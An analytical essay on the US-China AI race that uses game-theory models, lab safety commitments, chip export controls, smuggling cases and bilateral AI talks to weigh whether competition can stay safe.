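In one model, each country either develops AGI carefully or races. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 12 and getting it second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected payoff is 7. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of being first. But if either races, the extra danger subtracts from both countries' payoffs.

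If that loss is 2, a country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 8, which is more than the 7 it can expect if both are careful. If the other country is racing too, it can expect 5 from racing and only 2 from being careful. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 5 each although they could have had 7.

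If the loss is 4, a country that races alone can expect only 6, so it prefers to be careful as long as the other country is careful too. If the other country races, it does better by racing as well. This is a stag hunt, the game that Babic and Wong borrow.

In RAND's model, two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each country loses 2 if one races, and a further 4 if both do, perhaps because they might go to war. A country whose rival is racing then does better by holding back. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both die if neither swerves.

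The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second:

| Game | Both careful | Only the United States races | Only China races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7, 7 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Stag hunt | 7, 7 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | 7, 7 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 1, 1 |

Babic and Wong use the game of chicken to explain what a true race would look like, then argue that AI is not one. They think it is closer to a stag hunt, because the two countries can both gain from trade in AI and from preventing dangerous mistakes together. On the Policy Prompt podcast *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, Babic added that it does not look like a typical prisoner's dilemma either. He thinks the two countries are stuck hunting rabbits, the smaller prize each can get alone. One of his reasons is that the mathematics behind AI is well known, so AI has no secrets comparable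 to those of nuclear weapons. That reason is less convincing now that Anthropic keeps details of its methods secret.

Which game fits depends partly on facts that nobody knows yet. In the example, racing alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and being first is worth 10 more than being second, so the advantage is worth 3. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 3, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and if by more, it is a stag hunt. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world will value being first much more and see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks that hurried AI could kill everyone will see a stag hunt. Chicken fits if a race between two countries is so dangerous that a country would do better to lose than to join in.

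The games also call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worthless unless breaking it carries a penalty. In the stag hunt above, the United States should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that China will be careful too, so it needs reassurance and a way to check what China is doing. In chicken, a country gains by convincing its rival that it will race whatever happens. An American vow to win at any cost could be a sound tactic in that game, unless Beijing had already made the same vow.

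The rivalry between the United States and China may combine three kinds of strategic game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two governments could then, for example, agree on how to test models while still racing to build them.

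### How bad must the danger be before rivals slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in their model. Firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but hold back if it is high, even without a government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either behaviour can last, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

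In this model, the leader holds back by pausing when it gets too far above the safe level, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Many American officials would dislike this. The leader in the model accepts it because it fears the disaster more than it values its lead, but a government that saw the lead as a matter of national survival probably would not.

Other models suggest that rivals might accept a great deal of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple version of the race in which each player develops either safely or unsafely throughout. If both are developing safely, either can gain by switching to unsafe development unless it carries at least a 51.5% risk of losing everything. Unsafe development remains a stable outcome unless the risk is above 92.1%. These thresholds depend on the prizes in the game,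 so they are a poor guide to the real thresholds, but they show how a large prize can make a terrible risk look worth taking.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and describes conditions under which countries race even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose even more by coming second. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to help then, since they change neither the prize nor the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other.

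Countries that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because one that cheats may lose the other's cooperation for years. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to several rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. They found that cooperation is easier while AGI is still unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This is a good argument for negotiating early. But careful development may not bring such benefits, because a company that releases better models sooner can earn more from them immediately.

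### Does a race leave enough time for safety research?

Supporters of a race can argue that slowing down would not help safety research much. Researchers need advanced models to study and hope to use them as assistants, and slower progress would delay those models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers also need time with each generation of models. If AI advances twice as fast, a better model replaces each one in half the time, so researchers know less about how to control AI when it reaches a given level of capability. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes this example seem less hypothetical.

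But AI could also speed up safety research. If it doubled the pace of both AI development and safety research, safety researchers would have half the time but get as much done. The balance depends on how much of its AI labour a company uses for safety, and a company with a rival close behind has a reason to use most of it to make better models. Some work also cannot go much faster, because laboratories need people to make decisions and legislators need time to debate.

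Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research helps developers know when to stop, for example by testing whether a model can help build weapons or whether it deceives its users. This research is of little use to a company that will not stop.

Even perfect control over AI would leave other dangers. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, a rival could attack before the project was finished, or institutions could break down under rapid change. Several of these dangers need political solutions. If five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. A technical breakthrough that removed only one of the five would still leave a risk of about 19%.

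They illustrate their case with payoffs. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival doesn't race.

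With these numbers, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). The game would become a stag hunt if racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, but in the table it is worth exactly 3. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. That is plausible if China is not yet racing, as the public evidence suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

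### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states developing a powerful technology. Each can wait until it fully understands the technology, use a weaker but safer version now, or use the most powerful version it can build.

In one example with fairly low enmity, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states hold off while one is ahead, or use something safer if they are level. The leader begins to take risks when the chance is slightly below 20%, and the state that is behind does too when it is below about 17%. A small safety improvement that reduced the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would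 take risks instead of only the leader.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a large enough improvement in safety still reduces the total risk. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using their most dangerous technology. This gives some support to sharing safety methods with a rival even when relations are bad. Reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely in the model.

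*Safety Not Guaranteed* challenges the idea that a larger lead is always safer. It argues that a state far behind usually waits, because it has little chance of winning. But a state that is only a little behind, very hostile and fairly capable may gamble on technology it doesn't fully understand, because it sees no other way to win. If that state catches up, the danger falls, because it can achieve as much with a safer version.

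China could be a capable laggard. Its best models are probably only months behind America's, and how hostile it is depends partly on American policy. If so, a modest American lead might be more dangerous than either a very large lead or none. However, Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI to use, and a country that is not trying to win a race has less reason to take risks with safety.

### Rules that politicians dropped or blocked

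Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the political version of racing the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules because every month gained matters more for its security than the risks the rules would reduce.

Politicians often make this argument. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and added that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and spy on people. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

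Abiri thinks deregulation fails even as a way to win the race, partly because a lead soon disappears. The gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. If so, safety and speed conflict less than Armstrong's model assumes. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and a rule that makes a car company build cleaner engines may not be much like one that makes an AI laboratory stop training a model.

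These examples show that the race with China is a common argument against safety rules, but not that it is the main reason politicians oppose them. Abiri notes that companies also prefer to operate without oversight. Some would probably fight the same rules even if China had no AI industry.

### What laboratories have given up

The behaviour of laboratories is better evidence, because they decide how much to test a model and when to release it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

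The retreat is what we would expect from the race models. A company that stops alone loses its position while its rivals keep building the technology it fears. A company that promises to stop only if others do risks much less, but its promise may never take effect.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival American AI companies, soon voiced support for Amodei's September call to slow down. Voicing support commits a company to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that the company would slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown, and they cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the biggest companies from competition.

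On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Anthropic made these decisions without a binding agreement with its rivals, so competition does not rule out every voluntary sacrifice.

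Anthropic's six-week training delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments at Anthropic and work at other companies will continue in the meantime. But the forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the delay could be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal or misuse.

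Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, also gave up some capability for safety when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot would have kept the higher score if it had cared only about matching American models, so its choice is evidence that companies trying to catch up do not always neglect safety.

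But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33% on the same test, so the new one is much better at hacking even after Moonshot's precaution. Because it is open-weight, people can also try to train the missing skills back in. The precaution did little harm to Moonshot's competitive position, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models. Laboratories seem willing to sacrifice some speed or ability for safety, but neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has yet given up its place in the race.

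### The race between American companies

Critics can object that the most intense race is between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that peace with China would not relieve the pressure these companies put on each other. Their best models are very close in capability. A company that is weeks ahead of an American rival and months ahead of a Chinese one has more reason to worry about the American rival.

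Armstrong's model supports this objection. The leader's safety depends on its lead over whichever rival is most tempted to overtake it. More teams usually means a closer race, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 0.5 as before, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% when every team knows the others' capabilities.

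Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.2 between them, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival, with an enmity of 0.8. Competition with the American rival limits the company's safety to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is lower than the 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 that competition with the Chinese rival would allow. If enmity with the Chinese rival fell to 0.3, that competition would allow full safety, but competition with the American rival would still limit the company's safety to 0.25.

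Advocates of healthy competition can reasonably reply that the US government could require all American companies to take the same precautions, so that none would lose its position by being careful. No authority could impose such a rule on both the United States and China. The usual argument against imposing one on American companies is that China would overtake a regulated American industry. Better relations with China would weaken that argument and so could indirectly make the race between American companies safer, although companies that dislike regulation for other reasons would still oppose it.

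The same example shows how much the United States could improve safety on its own. A law that stopped American companies from undercutting each other could raise safety from 0.25 to 0.375, even if relations with China did not improve. If the law demanded more than that, the Chinese company would have a reason to cut corners and overtake. The United States would need a larger lead over China or less enmity with it to raise safety further.

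## Do limits on selling chips to China make conflict less likely?

A larger American lead would make an AI race safer only if pursuing it did not make the two countries much more hostile. The United States tries to hold China back mainly through export controls on AI chips. Supporters think the controls make war less likely by keeping China's armed forces weaker and giving American laboratories time to be careful. Opponents think Beijing learns from the controls that it cannot rely on trade with the United States, and so has less to lose from a conflict.

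### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced the first broad controls on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and the administration tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to AI processors quickly.

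US policy on chip exports changed direction several times in 2025. In January, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips across much of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April, the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, then asked for 15% of the revenue in August. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much better H200 if the company paid the government 25%, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

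These reversals partly reflect the different aims of the Biden and Trump administrations. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) explains that Biden's officials wanted to delay China's most advanced AI as much as they could. Trump's officials cared more about having the whole world, including some Chinese companies, run American models on American chips, which they thought would preserve American leverage.

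China has leverage of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets that go into electric cars, drones and missiles. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford soon ran short of magnets and had to halt production at a Chicago car plant for a week. In September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Beijing answered on 9 October with much wider rules, which covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and barred sales to foreign armed forces. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and both governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

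The next big American change, on 19 November 2026, closed a gap in the controls. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already provided that much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or they may face export restrictions.

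The limit for a data centre is low, at roughly 760 H200 chips, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is a total score of 12 million.

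Congress wants stricter limits. In December 2026 the House added three export control bills to its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act concerns checks on where exported chips end up, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML. As of 9 December, Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure.

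### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate the market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

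But a large share of the home market does not mean a large supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could increase production.

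Memory is a particular problem for Chinese chipmakers. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own memory. Huawei's engineers are working on a memory design with a connection twice as wide as the current standard, but it is still far from mass production.

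The export controls therefore both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers. Limits on finished chips keep Nvidia out of China, which gives Huawei customers it might not have won, but Huawei cannot make enough chips for them because the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines and memory.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders could mean that Beijing is willing to accept worse chips now to develop its own industry. But until the day before he spoke, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, so they had less reason to buy the H200. If orders rise now that renting is harder, renting was probably the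 main reason they were low; if they don't, China is probably serious about doing without Nvidia.

The best evidence that the controls slow Chinese laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026).

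If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its typical lag would grow by about three months rather than six, provided that each new model caught up as well as before. This is because its newest model would be six months old on average, up from three. If the best American models double in capability every three months, as METR's findings suggest they might, they would be twice as far ahead of Moonshot's as they would otherwise be.

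Preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can also delay Chinese laboratories. Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, missed its planned November release of a flagship model partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic can guard against it without export controls, so the United States can protect some of its lead without restricting trade. Z.AI also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three to four times the size. Engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to make models more efficient.

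### Smuggled chips and Huang's testimony

Some of China's progress since 2022 depended on chips the controls were meant to keep out. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, so the scale of the smuggling is very uncertain.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a defendant to the largest known chip-smuggling case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shuwei Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering Nvidia servers for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies makes parts for missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three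 on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers after sending the real ones to China. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the scheme's value at $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 60,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the rest of the server. One defendant is awaiting trial and two are fugitives, so no court has tested these claims.

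In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Five days before the new charges, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed a long supply chain, in which a customer's customer might resell the chips. He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had prevented some inspections. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed.

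In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with banned Blackwell chips, using others in Thailand, and distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, Kimi K3, one of China's best models, is weaker evidence of how well a Chinese laboratory can perform without American chips than it seemed when it came out.

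### Do the controls hold back China's army?

Supporters' most direct argument for the limits is that China's armed forces should not have American chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

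A general chip shortage would probably hurt China's hospitals and start-ups before it hurt the military. If China had a million AI chips and its military needed 50,000, export controls that halved the total would still leave ten times as many as the military needed, and the government could supply the military first. Military contractors can also run DeepSeek's open-weight models on modest hardware.

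The argument for chip controls is much stronger for cyberattack, where the best models have a real advantage and take enormous computing power to train. If the controls delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by several months, American companies have longer to fix their software. But delaying a Chinese model by a year would have little effect on the missiles and ships that would largely decide a war over Taiwan.

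### Does the lead buy caution?

If the controls add three months to the American lead, American laboratories could use that time for testing. Anthropic's latest voluntary delay was six weeks, so three months would allow two delays of that length. This is a good argument for controls if the laboratories plan to slow down.

The politicians who support the controls mostly want the lead for other reasons. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that there would be a winner in this race and that "losing this race is not an option". David Feith, a former national security official, emphasised America's technological, economic and security advantages when he defended the controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). Warren is an exception, because she wants to limit AI development at home as well as keep chips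 from China's military. Her combination would make AI development more cautious, but controls without limits at home could let American companies race with a larger head start while making Beijing more hostile.

### Can Washington trade the controls for something?

The events of October 2025 suggest that mutual dependence can restrain governments. Each government had found something the other could not easily replace, and within weeks the United States suspended its wider blacklist and China suspended its wider rare-earth rules. However, a dispute over export licences is much less dangerous than one over Taiwan.

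But a government cannot both keep a control to protect its lead and offer to lift it in a deal. If Washington thinks Blackwell chips would help China overtake it, it should not sell them in exchange for rare-earth magnets, however many China offers. The AI Overwatch Act would also leave the president less to offer, because he could not promise Blackwell sales while the ban lasted. He could still offer H200 sales, but Chinese companies have ordered so few H200s that Beijing seems unlikely to concede much for them.

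### Did earlier restrictions speed China up?

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues against the controls on historical grounds. The United States has restricted China's access to technology since the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Kulacki concludes that these restrictions failed to slow Chinese progress, and cites analysts who think the restrictions sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. He accepts that nobody can know how China would have developed without them.

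That admission weakens his conclusion considerably. China became richer and trained far more engineers over those decades, so its technology would have improved under almost any American policy. Some of his examples, such as barriers to Chinese solar panels and electric cars, limit China's sales to Americans but don't stop it from learning from them. Space is a better example for him. Congress stopped NASA from working with China in 2011, and China later built its own space station. But China had approved its plan for a station in 1992, so the ban may have changed very little.

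A fair test of the controls' effect would compare similar products that the United States did and did not restrict. Suppose Chinese companies' share of their home market rose after 2022 by 40 percentage points in AI chips, and by 25 points in similar chips that American companies could still sell there. The controls would then explain about 15 points of the increase in AI chips. Researchers would need to choose the unrestricted chips carefully, because Beijing spends the most on the industries it expects Washington to cut off.

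Huawei's share of the Chinese chip market can rise even while Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, since it could supply 90% of a market that the controls had made much smaller. A much better measure of whether the controls have slowed these laboratories is the total computing power available to them, including smuggled and rented chips. On current evidence, the controls have probably sped up China's chip industry and slowed its AI laboratories. The first effect could eventually outweigh the second, but Huawei's output suggests that this is still years away.

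### Can Beijing still count on trade?

According to Copeland's theory, a country that expects to lose important trade has more reason to fight while it can. The controls have grown from chips to memory and then to rented computing power, and each step suggests that another will follow. Scott said the door to China "must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away. When Congress added bills on chip curbs to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

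Limits on selling chips to China are less dangerous than the American oil embargo on Japan was in 1941. Japan's navy burned oil every day and would have run out within about two years. Chips that China already has keep working, and its factories make more each month, so Beijing faces no deadline to act. Chips are also a small part of the relationship between the two countries. Bessent says the United States wants to reduce its risks without cutting itself off from China, and in November the two governments were still discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other.

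In Copeland's theory, the risk of conflict depends on whether Beijing expects the restrictions to stop at AI chips. A series of small, unexpected changes would do more to convince China that trade was ending than a narrow rule that stayed the same for ten years. The reversals of 2025 probably weakened China's confidence in future trade somewhat, even when they loosened the controls, because Chinese companies learned that Washington could withdraw permission within a few months.

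### A new reason to blockade Taiwan?

The controls also change who would lose most if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. They keep Chinese AI companies from ordering the most advanced chips from TSMC, while American companies still depend on TSMC.

Suppose the United States has 70 units of AI computing power and China has 10. Each year the United States adds 35 units from chips made in Taiwan, and China, which cannot buy there, adds 5 from its own factories. After two years they have 140 and 20, so the American advantage is still seven to one. If a blockade had stopped Taiwan's factories at the start, they would have 70 and 20, and the advantage would have fallen to three and a half to one. If China had also been buying all its chips from Taiwan, the blockade would have left the advantage at seven to one. A blockade would therefore help China in the AI race only because China has already lost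 access to Taiwan's best factories.

The chip limits probably give China only a small motive to attack Taiwan compared with Beijing's political claim to the island, and a war would still harm China far more than it helped. But the motive would grow if Chinese leaders came to share the American belief that AI decides everything. They would then see the limits as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker, and would have a reason to act before the American lead became overwhelming.

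### Do lost sales hurt American research?

Nvidia says it has lost the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American companies need foreign sales to fund research and to keep programmers around the world using their software.

So far, the limits have not visibly hurt Nvidia's research. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion in the year to January 2025, and it spent far more on research, although it could still sell weaker chips to China for most of that time. When customers elsewhere want every chip Nvidia can make, most chips that would have gone to China go to other buyers instead. The same may happen with rented chips. The Business Times reports that renting one of Nvidia's best chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients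 to replace Chinese ones. Worries about AI spending could also explain the fall in price.

Export limits would cost Nvidia more if demand for AI chips fell, because it would then have fewer other buyers to replace its Chinese customers. The limits already cost the makers of chipmaking machines more. ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, and it cannot find other buyers as easily as Nvidia can. The longer-term danger is that Huawei uses profits from a protected home market to compete with American companies elsewhere.

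### Why advocates of healthy competition disagree

People who want healthy competition can disagree about the controls even if they accept all this evidence. Raimondo ran the department that introduced them, Huang wants to sell more chips, and Kulacki thinks the whole approach makes war more likely. Castro argues for competition without taking a position on chip sales.

Supporters and opponents of the limits disagree partly about what fair competition should allow. People who see an AI chip as an ordinary product will regard a ban as cheating by the country that is ahead, while those who see it as part of a weapon will regard the ban as one of the rules that keep competition peaceful, much as governments trade freely in cars but not in missiles. Neither comparison is quite right, because AI chips have both civilian and military uses.

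They also disagree about how soon AI will become dangerously powerful. In an invented example, China would get 10 units of computing power this year without controls, and its supply would grow by 20% a year. With controls it would get only 3 units, but its own factories would then increase the supply by 50% a year. China would have less computing power under the controls for the first six years and more from the seventh year on. Someone who expects the dangerous period to come within five years would support the controls, while someone who expects it in fifteen would worry that the controls had helped to create a stronger and more hostile rival. Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to keep that 50% growth rate down.

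Controls on the best chips and on sales to military suppliers seem easiest to combine with healthy competition, provided that Washington says clearly what it will not restrict. China would still object, but it would have less reason to expect a complete break. The defence bill's restrictions on Blackwell chips could fit this description. Scott's promise to lock the door and throw away the key does not, because Beijing would then have nothing to gain from restraint.

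## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and could each check the other?

The hardest of the four premises to defend is that one country can show restraint without the other exploiting it. This depends on what the United States and China have promised each other and whether either could detect the other breaking a promise. So far they have promised little, and neither can verify most of what the other has promised.

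### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, their governments did announce one agreement, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a broader document on military AI, but China had declined to. Beijing may find it easier to accept a single narrow rule than a long list.

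The talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed to a new round on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

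The two governments did not sign a treaty on AI at the summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of outcomes late that night, and Beijing published its own the next day.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the most ambitious promise so far, which concerned human involvement in military decisions.

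| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

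*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts together, and they otherwise match almost word for word. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing, however, has kept writing "artificial intelligence".

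The difference in terms might matter if a future American administration went back to using "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people. Its lawyers could then argue that a promise about "SI" had never covered ordinary software that picks targets.

### Did Beijing confirm the pledge on military decisions?

Beijing's published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not confirm the pledge. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The agency's longer Chinese-language report, *Xi Jinping meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on super intelligence. Neither report mentions military decisions. A week later, a reporter asked China's defence ministry (2026) about military contacts in light of the summit. The spokesman promised to carry out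 what the presidents had agreed but did not mention AI.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had already used that phrase in Washington in September. He may have meant it to cover weapons, but it could equally be about a chatbot that ignores its instructions.

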